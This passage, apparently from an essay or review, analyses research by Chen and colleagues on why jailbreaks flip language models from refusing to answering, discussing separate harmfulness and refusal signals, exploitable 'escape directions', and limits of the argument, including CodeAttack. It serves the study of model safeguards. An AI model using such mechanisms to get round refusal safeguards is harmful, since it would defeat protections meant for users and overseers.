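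In the experiments, when jailbreaks succeeded, the model's change from refusing to answering mostly followed the contribution from the final mismatch. This agrees with the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and it suggests why very different prompts might exploit the same gap.

But the argument establishes less than the word "structural" may suggest. A model could be safe in practice without eliminating the directions completely, if any that remained were too weak for a realistic prompt to exploit. Attackers also have to use actual words, whereas the mathematics allows the prompt's numbers to change continuously, and an escape direction may not correspond to any text. Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that the model still interprets the request as harmful, so their argument doesn't apply to CodeAttack if the code does hide the harm.
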